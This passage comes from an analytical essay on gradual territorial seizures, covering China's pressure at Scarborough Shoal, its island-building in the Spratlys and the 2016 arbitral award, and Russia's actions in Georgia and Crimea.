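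From late 2024 China added legal claims to the patrols. It began by publishing baselines around the shoal, the lines from which a state measures its territorial sea. On 10 September 2025 it declared a nature reserve on the north-eastern side. The next month the Philippine coast guard photographed two new Chinese buoys, one about 10 metres across outside the northern tip and a smaller one inside the lagoon. AMTI (2025) judged that the buoys could collect little that Chinese patrol ships could not, and that their purpose was mainly political. Because the buoys float and carry no crew, they do not cross what AMTI calls implicit American red lines against reclaiming land or building permanent structures. They also let Beijing say that it has kept to a 2002 declaration with ASEAN against occupying empty reefs, a declaration it regularly cites against the Philippines elsewhere.

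On 25 May 2026 a larger floating platform, six metres by six, appeared in the lagoon. Manila said there were people on it. Philippine officials feared it was the start of an island base, according to ABC News' *Philippines protests China's floating 'structure' on disputed South China Sea shoal* (2026). There was a precedent at Mischief Reef, where China had put up what it called fishermen's shelters in the 1990s. On 11 June, *Alleged 'new structure' on China's Huangyan Dao is a temporary research facility* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, said the platform was a temporary station belonging to an oceanographic institute. It also announced Chinese sanctions on the Philippine defence secretary. On 16 June Manila vowed to block any structure at the shoal, and on 17 June the platform was gone.

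China may have removed the platform because of the protests, or because the scientists had finished. It had already called the platform temporary, so it could leave without appearing to retreat, as Schelling's intruder can if he has claimed all along that his trespass was an accident. China also learned how Manila and Washington would react to a crewed object in the lagoon, and the buoys stayed in place.

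The pressure increased over the summer. Zheng (2026), in *China and Philippines in rare naval stand-off near disputed Scarborough Shoal*, reported a confrontation in June between the two navies, rather than the usual coast guards. On 30 July China's coast guard said it had used verbal warnings, blocking and water cannon to drive vessels away. On 1 August four Chinese authorities issued 16 articles of management rules for the nature reserve. According to Feng (2026), in *China strengthens Huangyan Dao control through PLA, CCG drills, reserve rules*, the rules ban taking coral or giant clams and fishing without authorisation, and require the coast guard to patrol and investigate. The coast guard also practised boarding, seizing and towing ships near the shoal that day.

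The rules reverse the roles of April 2012, when Philippine sailors boarded Chinese boats over coral and giant clams. Chinese officers now have written instructions to stop Filipinos from taking either. If a Chinese crew arrests a Filipino fisherman under the rules, Beijing can describe the arrest as routine conservation work and any Philippine ship that intervenes as obstructing the police.

Neither side has backed down since. Villamente's *Philippines' DND Rejects China's Call to Abandon Bajo de Masinloc* (2026) reported on 8 August that the Philippine defence department had refused a Chinese demand to give up the shoal. China's coast guard said in October that it had stepped up its patrols that month, and the armed forces said they had done the same in November. The military and the coast guard both patrolled on 29 November, according to People's Daily's *China conducts military, law-enforcement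 patrols around Huangyan Dao* (2026).

### Measuring the patrols

The best evidence of the build-up at sea is AMTI's (2026) count of ship-days. A ship-day is one coast guard ship near the shoal on one day, so three ships that stay for ten days make 30. Dividing the totals by the number of days gives roughly how many Chinese coast guard ships were there at a time.

| Period | Chinese coast guard ship-days | Average ships per day |
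|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 516 | 1.4 |
| 2025 | 1,099 | 3.0 |
| January–June 2026 | 933 | 5.2 |

In May 2026 the average reached seven. AMTI has tracked Chinese coast guard ships regularly since 2019 and has seen nothing on this scale anywhere else in the South China Sea. The ships often patrolled a perimeter about 30 nautical miles from the shoal. Six to eight maritime militia vessels, which are nominally civilian but work for the Chinese state, were inside that perimeter.

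AMTI takes these figures from the automatic identification system, which ships use to broadcast their position by radio. Crews can switch it off, and satellite images of an encounter on 27 May showed ships that were not transmitting, so the true numbers are probably higher. Some of the increase could come from Chinese crews leaving their transmitters on more often, but this is unlikely to account for a near-fourfold rise in the daily average.

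Ship-days measure presence, which is only part of control. They do not record how many Filipino boats turned back or never set out. AMTI's count of days on which Chinese and Philippine government ships met comes closer to measuring control. There were 112 such days in the first half of 2026, or about three in every five. Chinese ship-days rose from 90 a month in the first half of 2025 to 156 a year later. Philippine ship-days also rose, from 30 a month to 43, so Beijing can present its build-up as a response, although China added about five ship-days for each one the Philippines added.

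### The American warning of 2016

China has still not built an island at the shoal, despite the many ships around it. One popular explanation is that Barack Obama forbade it. In March 2016 Admiral John Richardson, the head of the US Navy, said publicly that Chinese survey activity might mean Scarborough was next for *reclamation*, the dredging of sand onto a reef to make dry land. China had been doing this on a large scale in the Spratly Islands farther south. An outpost at Scarborough would have put Manila, and bases that American forces had recently gained permission to use, within easy reach of Chinese radar and missiles.

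Obama met Xi Jinping in Washington at the end of that month. Nobody reported a warning at the time, though a Lowy Institute analyst speculated that Obama might have cautioned Xi against new dredging. In July, the *Financial Times* reported that Obama had told Xi that reclamation at Scarborough would have serious consequences, and that Chinese ships had then left the area. Drum (2016) quoted the report at length in *Mother Jones*.

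Meanwhile, the United States had flown four A-10 attack aircraft near the shoal and sent an aircraft carrier group back to the South China Sea, but had reportedly cancelled a naval patrol near Mischief Reef that would have embarrassed Beijing. In May, Cooper and Douglas (2016) offered the hypothesis in *Successful Signaling at Scarborough Shoal?* that these moves together formed a private threat that left Beijing a way out. In their account, Washington had shown that it would accept some risk and had made its position known before any dredging began. By keeping quiet in public, it let Xi hold back without humiliation.

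The Philippine defence secretary, Delfin Lorenzana, gave it some support in March 2017, when he told a forum that the Americans had reported barges loaded with soil and building materials heading for Scarborough the previous June. "I think the Americans told the Chinese, 'Don't do it,'" he said, adding that the Chinese had stopped "for some reason". His account is second-hand and doesn't fit easily with the *Financial Times* story. If barges set out in June, Obama's warning in March had not been enough, and something else must have turned them back. The ships didn't stay away either. NDTV reported in September 2016 that Manila had photographs of four Chinese coast guard vessels and six others near the shoal, though China's ambassador denied that they were there.

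It is also unclear what Xi had intended. A former American official told the *Financial Times* that the Chinese military was pressing for action and that the question seemed to be about to reach Xi, but that there was no sure sign he had decided. Satellite images from late March showed no dredging. China had told Trillanes it would not build on the shoal, and by then it had not done so for almost four years. The warning cannot explain why China did not build during those years, and the reef would be just as empty today if Xi had never meant to build on it.

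China had other reasons not to build on the shoal. Construction would have openly broken the 2002 declaration and, after October 2016, ruined China's promising relations with Duterte. China could also get most of what it wanted with ships.

China's actions since 2025 are better evidence for deterrence than the fact that it has not built an island at the shoal. Buoys, a floating platform that disappeared within a month and a reserve that exists only on paper would be odd choices for a government that was not worried about how others would respond to permanent construction. They suggest that Beijing believes there is a line it should not cross and is operating close to it. That belief may come as much from the wider alliance, and from a wish to avoid objections from ASEAN, as from anything Obama said in 2016.

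If the warning did work, then in Maass's terms it raised the punishment China could expect for building at the shoal, but not for sending another patrol ship or issuing another regulation. American caution also restrained the Philippines. Lorenzana later said that in July 2016, shortly before an arbitral tribunal ruled on the Philippine case against China, he had wanted to send a small force to drive the Chinese away, but the US defence secretary had telephoned to ask for restraint. In Gulf Times' *Navy deployment plan in disputed shoal dropped*, he names the caller as Robert Gates, who had left office five years earlier, so his memory of the details is doubtful. But the request is consistent with American policy in 2012. Washington wanted to prevent both an island at Scarborough and a fight over the shoal, and China could avoid both while keeping the shoal.

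## Island-building in the Spratlys and the 2016 arbitral award

China holds Scarborough Shoal with ships, which it could withdraw. Its gains in the Spratly Islands, farther south, are much harder to undo because it has turned reefs into land. It built seven artificial islands there, starting in late 2013 and finishing most of the dredging by mid-2015. The Philippines had already begun a legal case against China, and in July 2016 an international tribunal decided most of it in Manila's favour. The case applied most directly to the island-building at Mischief Reef, which lies within 200 nautical miles of the Philippine island of Palawan and was submerged at high tide before the dredging.

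### From huts to a runway

In January 1995 the Philippines learned of fibreglass structures flying the Chinese flag at four places on Mischief Reef. Filipino fishermen reported about 1,000 uniformed men there and on eleven ships nearby. The tribunal reconstructed the reef's history, largely from Philippine records, in the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The South China Sea Arbitration* (2016). According to those records, China first denied building a base. In March its foreign minister said fishing authorities had put up "typhoon shelters" to protect Chinese fishermen.

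China's embassy in Manila also blamed "low-level functionaries" who it said had acted without Beijing's knowledge, much as Schelling's intruder says that his trespass was unauthorised. The political scientist Andrew Chubb, in *Measuring state behavior in maritime and territorial disputes*, gives good reason to disbelieve the embassy. He cites the recollections of Liu Guojun, the regional fisheries official who organised the operation. Liu received a top-secret order in August 1994, and two vice-ministers told him that "the higher levels" had decided to occupy the reef.

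Manila asked China to remove its ships. In May 1995 Chinese vessels blocked a Philippine ship that was taking journalists to the reef. ASEAN and the United States expressed concern more openly than ever before. China kept the reef but went back to slower and quieter advances elsewhere.

In October 1998 China announced that the weather had damaged the shelters and it would repair them. By the following February it had removed two of the four and enlarged the others into three-storey buildings on concrete platforms, with wharves, a helipad and new communications equipment. When Manila objected, Chinese officials said that the supposed radar was only satellite dishes for the men on the reef to watch television. They had also suggested that other countries might use the shelters once conditions were "ripe", but China never let Filipino fishermen in.

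Little changed for the next fifteen years, until large-scale construction began in January 2015. By late May the Philippine defence secretary had identified about 32 dredgers, 32 cargo ships and three ocean tugs at Mischief Reef. In October a new island covered the reef's whole northern half, and by November the new land measured 5.58 square kilometres. Workers had also opened a channel 250 metres wide into the lagoon, built seawalls and levelled a strip about 3,000 metres long, which became a runway.

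Three of China's seven islands, including Mischief, now have runways. Chubb writes that these can take bombers and large civilian aircraft, and he also lists fighter hangars, extensive radar and anti-ship missiles. China sent the missiles to the Spratlys in 2018, 23 years after it built the fishermen's huts, and American press reports placed some of the missiles on Mischief.

### The whole programme and its justifications

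The other six islands stand on Cuarteron, Fiery Cross, Gaven, Hughes, Johnson and Subi reefs. The US Defense Department put the total new land at more than 3,200 acres, or about 13 square kilometres, of which Mischief makes up over two-fifths. China had seized these six reefs in 1988, in an operation that led to a naval battle with Vietnam, so the dredging took no outpost from anyone and left rivals with no newly lost territory to try to recover.

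China added to its official explanation as construction continued. In April 2015 a foreign ministry spokeswoman listed rescue at sea, weather forecasting, research and services for fishing boats, but also mentioned "necessary military defense". In August the foreign minister, Wang Yi, said China had finished reclaiming land at the end of June and would next build lighthouses, a weather station and medical facilities. On 25 September President Xi Jinping told reporters in Washington, at a press conference with Barack Obama, that "China does not intend to pursue militarization" of the islands.

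Xi's 2015 remark, often described as a broken promise, stated an intention and did not define militarisation. His foreign ministry had already reserved the right to defend the islands, and when the missiles arrived in 2018, Beijing cited increased American naval patrols. Even so, few people who heard Xi in 2015 would have expected missile batteries and fighter hangars. In Maass's model, the remark lowered xR, the further losses that others feared, while they were still deciding how to respond to the new islands.

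### Where others could have stepped in

The huts of 1995 were the easiest to remove, but eight Chinese ships, three of them large warships, were at or near the reef. The Philippines had a weak navy, and the United States had closed its bases there in 1992. Manila had another chance in 1998, when China gave notice of its "repairs", and responded by demanding that China dismantle the structures. By 2015, it would have had to obstruct dozens of ships to stop the construction. It sent a written protest on 3 February, and China replied nine days later that building in the Spratlys was a matter of Chinese sovereignty. No other country tried to stop the dredgers physically.

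The United States responded most visibly with *freedom-of-navigation patrols*, in which a warship sails through waters to show that the United States rejects another state's claim to control them. The US Navy's first patrol near the new islands was in October 2015, when the destroyer *Lassen* passed Subi Reef, about four months after China said it had finished reclaiming land. In May 2017 another destroyer, the *Dewey*, practised rescuing a man overboard within 12 nautical miles of Mischief Reef. A foreign ship crossing a territorial sea is supposed to keep moving, so by stopping to hold a drill, the Navy treated the water as open sea.

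Naval patrols of this kind can keep a sea lane open and challenge a legal claim, but they don't take back land or stop construction. Paal (2016), in *A Chance to De-escalate South China Sea Tensions*, thought that Washington's unusually detailed publicity about the patrols was stirring up Chinese nationalism and making a hard line more attractive to China's leaders. He suggested a period of American restraint, which would at least show whether those leaders were determined to take a hard line anyway.

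Chubb's evidence gives some reason to think they were. Chinese internet searches for "South China Sea" rose only after China's policy had hardened, so public anger had not caused the change. But his search figures end in 2011, before the patrols near the islands began, so Paal could still be right about their later effect. China still objects to the patrols. Its navy criticised them again after talks with American officers in Hawaii in November 2025, according to the NUS Centre for International Law's *South China Sea News No. 146* (2025).

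### A plan, or growing means?

If China was following a plan, its rivals should have treated the huts of 1995 as the start of something much larger. Chubb's dataset of Chinese conduct from 1970 to 2015 offers evidence on whether there was a plan. He calls a statement or action "assertive" if it strengthens a state's position in a dispute. He found 132 cases in which China began a new kind of assertive behavior, or engaged in one more often or over a wider area than in the previous year. He ranked them by danger, from declarations such as new laws, through patrols and construction, to coercion and then the use of force. News coverage of the earlier decades is thin, so he relied heavily on Chinese agency yearbooks and chronologies written for officials.

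China advanced its position in all but four of those 46 years. The usual rate was about 1.8 new cases a year, but it rose to between 3.0 and 5.1 during four surges, which began in 1973, 1987, 1992 and 2007. The first three each lasted two or three years, and the fourth was still under way when the data ended. The fourth surge was also more coercive. Chubb counts 13 new or intensified forms of coercion in the 37 years before 2007 and 19 in the nine years from then on, about six times the earlier annual rate.

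The change began in 2007, before the 2008 financial crisis distracted Washington and before Xi took power in 2012, so neither of these popular explanations can account for it. Chubb traces the change to decisions around the turn of the century. In 1998 China passed a law claiming wide rights at sea, and in 1999 it set up China Marine Surveillance, the agency whose ships later intervened at Scarborough. In October 2000 the government set aside 1.6 billion yuan for 13 large patrol vessels. The first arrived in late 2004, and regular patrols of the South China Sea began in early 2007, once crews had learned to stay out for weeks at a time.

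This looks like planning, but the earlier surges look more like opportunism. China moved against South Vietnam's islands in 1974, when American help for Saigon was very unlikely. It entered the Spratlys when Soviet support for Vietnam was weakening, and took Mischief Reef after the Soviet Union had collapsed and American forces in the region had shrunk. Chubb attributes the artificial islands mainly to the greater resources available to Xi, and sees little reason to think another Chinese leader would have been much more restrained.

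The evidence therefore fits a long-standing aim, which China pursued when it had the means and the opportunity, better than it fits a timetable. It does not show that anyone in 1994 intended to build a runway on Mischief Reef. Chubb had no records of the top leaders' discussions, and his count measures how often China made assertive moves but not how large they were. He counted an average of 5.3 cases a year during the main dredging period, 2013 to 2015, barely more than the 5.1 for the whole period since 2007, because building an island of several square kilometres can count for no more than starting a new kind of patrol.

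A standing aim is almost as worrying for a defender as a plan, because a quiet decade may mean only that the other side is still building ships. Chubb also concludes that if steady expansion has become China's normal policy, stopping the next step requires compellence rather than deterrence, since Beijing would have to abandon a course it is already on. Schelling thought compellence was harder than deterrence.

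### Who built first?

China usually replies to criticism by saying that its neighbours got there first. This is largely true of occupation. By the end of the 1970s, other claimants held nearly all of the 15 natural islands and rocks in the Spratlys, and China had no foothold there until its push of 1987–88.

It is doubtful that the example of its neighbours drove China to act. A Chinese military source lists 14 features that other countries occupied between 1980 and 1988, but they took eight of those in the first three months of 1988, after China had moved in. In the two years before China's push, Vietnam and Malaysia took only three reefs, none of them dry land. Chubb accepts that the earlier occupations gave Beijing a moral and political justification, but doubts that it would have stayed away if its neighbours had been more restrained.

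The tribunal wrote in 2016 that other states' construction "pales in comparison" with China's recent work. That is no longer true of the area reclaimed. AMTI estimated that by March 2025 Vietnam had made about 70 per cent as much new land in the Spratlys as China. By August 2025 Vietnam had started filling in all 21 of the rocks and low-tide reefs it holds, and AMTI expected it to match China's total and probably pass it.

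Vietnam's programme makes it harder to treat island-building as an offence only China commits. It also complicates Chubb's later comparison of China, Vietnam and the Philippines, which identified China as the source of instability over the previous two decades, according to Radio Free Asia's *Report tracks China's assertiveness at sea over the decades*. His figures for all three stop in 2015, before most of Vietnam's dredging. Neither point gives China a right to build at Mischief Reef, where the legal question was whether China had the Philippines' permission.

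### A case that avoided sovereignty

The Philippines sued China on 22 January 2013, seven months after it lost Scarborough and before the large-scale dredging started. It brought the case under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which both countries had ratified. The convention gives a coastal state an *exclusive economic zone* (EEZ), waters up to 200 nautical miles from the coast in which it alone has rights to the fish, oil and other resources. The convention does not settle who owns an island, and it lets states opt out of compulsory rulings on certain subjects. China had done so in 2006 for disputes about sea boundaries and military activities.

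Manila's lawyers left aside the question of who owned the Spratlys and asked how much sea each feature could entitle its owner to claim. That entitlement depends on the feature's natural condition.

| Type of feature | Natural condition | Sea it can generate | The tribunal's findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full island | Dry at high tide and able to sustain human habitation or an economic life of its own | Territorial sea of 12 nautical miles, EEZ and continental shelf | None in the Spratlys |
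| Rock | Dry at high tide but able to sustain neither | Territorial sea only | Scarborough, Fiery Cross, Johnson, Cuarteron, Gaven (North) |
| Low-tide elevation | Dry only at low tide | None of its own | Mischief, Subi, Hughes |

The claim about Mischief Reef depended on these classifications. If one nearby feature had been a full island, its owner might have had an EEZ overlapping the Philippine one. The tribunal would then have had to draw a boundary to decide whose waters the reef lay in, which China's opt-out barred it from doing. Because no feature in the Spratlys was a full island, there was no overlap, and the tribunal could decide the claim without drawing a boundary.

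China told the court on 1 August 2013 that it did not accept the arbitration, and it never appeared. It argued that the case was really about sovereignty and boundaries, which the Philippines had presented as something else. The objection has some force, since a state that loses all claim to the waters around a reef will care little that the judges did not decide who owns nearby rocks. But the convention lets a tribunal decide on its own jurisdiction and proceed when a party is absent. The five arbitrators considered China's public statements and its December 2014 position paper, and ruled unanimously on 12 July 2016.

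### What the tribunal decided

The broadest holding concerned China's claim to historic rights to resources within the "nine-dash line", which encloses most of the South China Sea on Chinese maps. According to the Peace Palace Library's *The South China Sea Arbitration (12 July 2016) PCA Case No. 2013-19*, the tribunal reasoned that the waters beyond the territorial sea had been high seas before the convention, where ships from any country could fish. China therefore had no legal basis for claiming more than the convention allowed.

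The tribunal found that only the Philippines could build or authorise an artificial island at Mischief Reef, and that China's breach was "manifest". It found that China's earlier huts there had also needed Philippine permission, because it took China "at its word" that they were shelters for fishermen and so had an economic purpose.

China's insistence that the island-building was for civilian purposes made it easier for neighbours to tolerate, but also helped to give the tribunal jurisdiction over it. The arbitrators could not rule on a dispute about military activities, so China lost a good legal defence by denying that the work was military. Many people would have called a fortified island with a runway military, but the arbitrators declined to do so given China's repeated denials "at the highest level", and they cited Xi's statement in Washington. They decided that they had no jurisdiction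 over the dispute at Second Thomas Shoal, where Chinese ships faced Philippine marines.

The tribunal also found that China had unlawfully damaged the coral at all seven reefs. It found the construction unlawful for lack of Philippine consent only at Mischief Reef. Four of the other reefs are rocks whose ownership the tribunal had no power to decide, and the Philippines had not brought the same claim about Subi or Hughes. The usual summary, that the tribunal declared China's islands illegal, tends to omit this distinction.

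Finally, the arbitrators ruled that China had breached the duty of parties to a case not to make the dispute worse. By building while the case was going on, it had created "a fait accompli at Mischief Reef". The arbitrators used the phrase much as strategists do, for construction that they thought had made their decision much harder to carry out and the reef impossible to restore. The construction had also destroyed evidence. The small rocks and sandbanks that determined each reef's legal status were "literally buried under millions of tons of sand and concrete", so the tribunal relied heavily on historical sources.

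### Ten years of an unenforced ruling

The convention makes such awards final and binding but provides no means of enforcing them. China rejected the ruling at once and has not removed any of the islands it built. WPS Dispatch, a Philippine monitoring bulletin, reported steady deployments of Chinese navy, coast guard and militia vessels around several features in the Spratlys in *Approaching the 10th Anniversary of the Arbitral Award, China Intensifies Presence* (June 2026). The bases help China keep ships there, whatever the legal status of the water.

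Other governments have found the award more useful. On its tenth anniversary, 14 of them, including the United States, Japan, Australia, Germany and Britain, issued a joint statement (German Federal Foreign Office, *Joint Statement on the Tenth Anniversary*, 2026) calling the award "final, legally binding, and definitive" between China and the Philippines (quoted in GMA News, *PH, other countries reaffirm arbitral ruling invalidating China's claims*, 2026). The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea has also cited the award, according to the Philippine Department of Foreign Affairs' *DFA Statement on the Ninth Anniversary of the 2016 Arbitral Award* (2025). But the Philippines was the only Southeast Asian country among the 14, although Vietnam, Malaysia and Brunei also have claims that conflict with China's.

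Manila also uses the award in its routine work. In March 2026, Philippine ships took Filipino and foreign scientists to four islands in the Spratlys, a mission that WPS Dispatch presents as an exercise of rights confirmed by the award. Chinese forces watched but did not interfere. The Philippines has also filed a chart of Scarborough Shoal with the United Nations, citing the award among its legal grounds, according to PTV News' *PH deposits Bajo de Masinloc chart with UN*. The award supports the claim that the shoal has a territorial sea, but not Philippine sovereignty over it.

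China's claims have changed less than the award's supporters hoped. On 12 July 2026 its foreign ministry again refused to recognise the award and restated Chinese sovereignty over the islands of the South China Sea, which it listed by group (Feng, 2026, *China rejects joint hype over 'SCS Arbitration Award' 10 years on*). A claim to waters based on island groups sounds closer to the language of the convention than a line of dashes on a map. But in its official response of July 2016 Beijing had claimed historic rights as well as maritime zones based on the islands, and it has not renounced either. The award may have affected how China argues, but there is little sign that it has reduced the area China wants.

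The ministry also asked whether the countries that support the award had given up maritime rights of their own. The question is fair, because the tribunal set a high standard for a full island, and the United States and Japan both claim large zones around tiny, remote islets that might not meet it. Governments that praise the ruling while keeping those zones make it easier for Beijing to say the law is applied selectively. China's ambassador in Manila called the award "thoroughly illegal" (Chen, 2026, *Beijing renews attacks on landmark South China Sea ruling on 10th anniversary*).

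### Did the ruling come too late?

The award came too late to stop China from building on Mischief Reef. The case took three and a half years, while China covered half the reef with sand in less than one. By the time the arbitrators ruled, the chance of reversing the seizure (v in Maass's terms) was close to zero, and the award could not raise it.

Timing mattered much less for the surrounding sea. Under the convention, an artificial island has no territorial sea, however large it is, and the tribunal judged each reef by its natural state before the dredging. China's construction could therefore hide evidence of that state without changing the reef's legal status. If building on a reef could make it a full island in law, a late ruling would have been useless, and every claimant would have had a reason to dredge faster. China gained a base at Mischief but no legal right to the fish and gas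 around it, and other governments can cite the judgment when they refuse to recognise such a right. China can still chase boats away, so the ruling may be of little benefit to Filipino fishermen.

An earlier award is also unlikely to have saved the reef. China had refused to take part in the case before the large-scale dredging began, and it built while the case was under way, so the prospect of losing evidently did not deter it. The Philippines could have asked for an interim order to stop the work but instead made the construction a separate claim. China would probably have ignored such an order, but one issued in early 2015 would have given other governments something definite to support while the dredgers were still at Mischief Reef, several months before the first American patrol.

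## Russia's seizures in Georgia and Crimea

The areas Russia targeted in Georgia and Ukraine were inhabited, unlike the reefs that China turned into islands. Many of the residents were friendly to Moscow, and each time Russia said it was acting to protect them.

### Passports and peacekeepers

Abkhazia and South Ossetia are regions of Georgia that border Russia. Georgia lost control of large parts of both in the early 1990s, in wars against separatists who had some Russian support. Russia then supplied one of the three peacekeeping battalions in South Ossetia and, in practice, the entire force in Abkhazia. Many Georgians came to see these troops as protecting the separatists.

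From 2002 a new Russian citizenship law let people in Abkhazia and South Ossetia obtain Russian passports easily, and the vast majority did. Issuing passports costs almost nothing and is hard to answer with force, and each one gave Moscow another citizen to defend. Russia also subsidised South Ossetia's budget. In the spring of 2008 it lifted old restrictions on Abkhazia, authorised direct relations with both regions, reinforced its peacekeepers and sent troops to repair an Abkhaz railway over Georgia's protests. Georgians called this "creeping" annexation.

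Much of this account comes from the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on the Conflict in Georgia (2009), which the European Union commissioned after the war. It concluded that most of the passports had no force in international law, because Georgia had not consented and few holders had a real connection with Russia, such as family or long residence there.

### The war of August 2008

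On the night of 7 August 2008, after weeks of exchanges of fire, Georgian forces shelled Tskhinvali, South Ossetia's main town, with artillery and rockets. Russian forces stopped the Georgian advance, then pushed beyond South Ossetia and Abkhazia and set up positions in several Georgian towns, including Gori and the port of Poti. The two governments agreed a ceasefire on 12 August. Russian and South Ossetian forces reportedly kept advancing for some days and occupied Akhalgori, a district that Georgia had governed until the war. About 850 people died and more than 100,000 fled. On 26 August Russia recognised both regions as independent states.

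The Fact-Finding Mission found that Georgia's attack on Tskhinvali was unlawful. The Georgian government said it was repelling a Russian invasion. The investigators could not confirm that a large one had begun, though some Russian troops other than peacekeepers seemed to have entered early. They found that Russia was entitled to defend its peacekeepers, but that its campaign deep inside Georgia went far beyond defence and that its recognition of the two regions was also unlawful.

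Russia had also justified the war by saying that it was stopping a genocide and protecting its citizens. Its officials first said that Georgian forces had killed about 2,000 civilians in South Ossetia, but later reduced the figure to 162. The investigators found no basis for the charge of genocide, and found signs that South Ossetian fighters had practised ethnic cleansing against Georgians. They thought that a state could at most rescue and evacuate its nationals, and Russia's occupation of a port on the coast went beyond that. They declined to assign overall responsibility to one side.

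In *Salami Tactics*, Maass puts more of the blame on Moscow. He writes that separatist attacks goaded Georgia's president, Mikheil Saakashvili, into an assault that Vladimir Putin, then prime minister, used as a pretext. Even by his account, the war resembles the Scarborough standoff more than a quiet seizure, because the weaker side made the first large move and the stronger side responded with a much larger one.

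### Fences moved at night

Russia's later conduct in Georgia is much closer to the example of the farmer who moves his fence. In 2009 Russian forces began turning the edges of the two regions into something like a state border, a process usually called "borderisation". The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Georgia v. Russia (IV)* (2024) describes fences, barbed wire, watchtowers, patrols that detain people, and a few official crossing points where people need documents. The work sped up in 2013. According to Maass, the occupying forces became notorious locally for extending the fences at night.

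In 2013 Russian servicemen told Davit Vanishvili, aged 85, that the boundary ran through his village of Khurvaleti. He could stay in his house, on the South Ossetian side, or move to Georgian-held territory, and he chose to stay. Relatives and neighbours passed his pension and medicine through the boundary wire after dark, and in return he tended the graves they could no longer reach. Other villagers lost orchards, pasture or water. Between 2011 and September 2018, EU monitors used their hotline 2,741 times over people detained for crossing the boundary, or about once a day.

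Anyone could cut through a fence with wire cutters, but Russia has about 2,400 border guards across Abkhazia and South Ossetia and up to 3,800 soldiers in each, so a Georgian government that sent police to remove a fence would risk another war over a few acres. Only parts of the boundary line are marked, which also makes it harder to show that a new fence has crossed it.

Georgia took Russia to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled in 2024 that Russia had violated several human rights through borderisation, including the right to life. In October 2025 the court ordered Russia to pay compensation, according to its *Russia must pay Georgia over 253 million euros* (2025). Russia had ceased to be a party to the European human rights convention in 2022. Menabde (2025), in *Georgian Dream Not Expected to Demand Russia Pay ECHR Fine*, reported that opposition politicians and experts in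 Tbilisi expected Russia to ignore the order, as it had ignored earlier ones.

### Crimea, February and March 2014

Crimea, a peninsula in southern Ukraine, had about two million people, most of them Russian-speaking. Russia's Black Sea Fleet was based there, at Sevastopol, under an agreement with Kyiv. In February 2014, President Viktor Yanukovych fled after three months of protests, and a pro-Western interim government replaced him. *Lessons from Russia's Operations in Crimea and Eastern Ukraine* (Kofman, Migacheva and colleagues, 2017), a study for the US Army, reconstructs what followed.

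| Date | Events |
|---|---|
| 22–23 February | Elite Russian infantry and airborne battalions leave their bases, some of them for the coast facing Crimea. |
| 24 February | Sevastopol's council installs a Russian citizen as mayor. Russian marines drive into the city square, breaking the basing rules. |
| 25 February | A landing ship brings about 200 special-forces soldiers. |
| 26 February | Putin, by now president again, orders a snap inspection of 150,000 troops, which hides the movement of units towards Crimea. |
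| 27 February | Fifty special-forces soldiers posing as local militia seize the Crimean parliament. Unmarked soldiers surround Belbek air base. |
| 28 February | Eleven military helicopters cross without permission. Russian forces take Simferopol airport and start flying in paratroopers. |
| 1–2 March | Reinforcements arrive by sea. Russian units encircle Ukrainian bases, and warships trap the Ukrainian fleet in port. |
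| 6 March | The Crimean parliament sets a referendum for 16 March. Artillery, air defences and anti-ship missiles begin to arrive by ferry. |
| 16–18 March | Crimea holds the referendum, and Russia annexes it two days later. |
| 19–25 March | Russian forces take the remaining bases, mostly without resistance. |

Disguised soldiers also set up checkpoints on the roads to the mainland. Putin said on 4 March that there were no Russian soldiers in Crimea and that he had no plan to annex it. He suggested that the armed men were local "self-defence groups" who might have bought their uniforms in shops. He later admitted that Russian servicemen had backed them. About six people died in the operation.

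### Why Ukraine did not fight

On paper, Ukraine had the stronger force in Crimea, with at least 15,000 personnel and 41 tanks. Kofman and colleagues estimate that the Russian combat force at the end of February consisted of one incomplete marine brigade and several hundred special-forces soldiers. The Russians had hardly any heavy weapons.

Ukraine's leaders saw the situation very differently. Their security council met on 28 February. A parliamentary committee published the transcript in 2016, and Euromaidan Press' *Could Ukraine have fought off Crimean occupation?* (2019) includes an abbreviated English version. The acting defence minister, Ihor Tenyukh, thought that at most 2,000 of the troops in Crimea would obey an order to shoot. RFE/RL's *Behind Closed Doors* quotes his explanation that most were local men for whom "service means money". The whole country could gather about 5,000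 soldiers fit for combat, and he expected any sent to Crimea to die there.

Tenyukh also put the Russian forces in Crimea at more than 20,000, far above the later estimate of their combat strength. Yulia Tymoshenko, who led the largest party in the governing coalition, said that Russians there outnumbered Ukrainians ten to one, which was wrong even on Tenyukh's figures. Better intelligence might have encouraged a quick attempt to retake the parliament. But the council worried more about the 38,000 Russian troops that Tenyukh counted near the mainland border. He said that if they crossed in the morning, they could be in Kyiv by evening.

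The council also remembered Georgia. Prime Minister Arseniy Yatsenyuk argued that Russia wanted Ukraine to give it an excuse to invade, and Tymoshenko thought that Putin was waiting to repeat what he had done in Abkhazia. The head of the security service reported that American and German officials were asking Kyiv not to start active operations. During the meeting, the speaker of Russia's lower house, Sergei Naryshkin, telephoned to pass on threats from Putin. When the acting president, Oleksandr Turchynov, called a vote on martial law, only he voted in favour.

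The committee released the transcript to explain the government's inaction, so its choice of evidence is not neutral, but the defections the transcript describes were real. Kyiv promoted a new navy commander during the crisis, and he defected to Russia almost immediately. After the annexation, Ukraine's defence minister said only 6,500 of the 18,000 soldiers and family members in Crimea had chosen to leave for the mainland.

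Ukraine had about a week to reverse the seizure of Crimea. By early March Kyiv had lost effective command of its units there, and after 6 March an attacker from the mainland would have faced modern air defences and artillery guarding the few land routes. Western governments hoped that Moscow's denials meant it was looking for a way to back down. Kofman and colleagues think the denials did give Russia a way out if the operation went wrong. The denials also gave other governments a reason to wait during the days when the seizure could still have been reversed.

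### Russia's case for the annexation

Putin called the intervention a humanitarian mission to protect Russians from the new authorities in Kyiv. The claim had some basis, since the Ukrainian parliament had voted on 23 February to repeal the official status of the Russian language, and a far-right leader had threatened to bring armed men to Crimea. But Turchynov never signed the repeal, and the threat would at most justify protecting people in Crimea, not annexing it.

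The argument from self-determination is more serious. Ukraine's own interior minister told the security council that most Crimeans were pro-Russian. The official referendum result was 97 per cent in favour of joining Russia on a turnout of 83 per cent, or about four in five eligible voters. Maass cites figures that Putin's own Human Rights Council revealed by mistake, which put support at 50 to 60 per cent on a turnout of 30 per cent, or fewer than one in five eligible voters. The ballot did not offer the existing arrangement as an option, and voters had ten days' notice and foreign soldiers in their streets. Many Crimeans probably welcomed the change, but a vote held under these conditions could not show how many.

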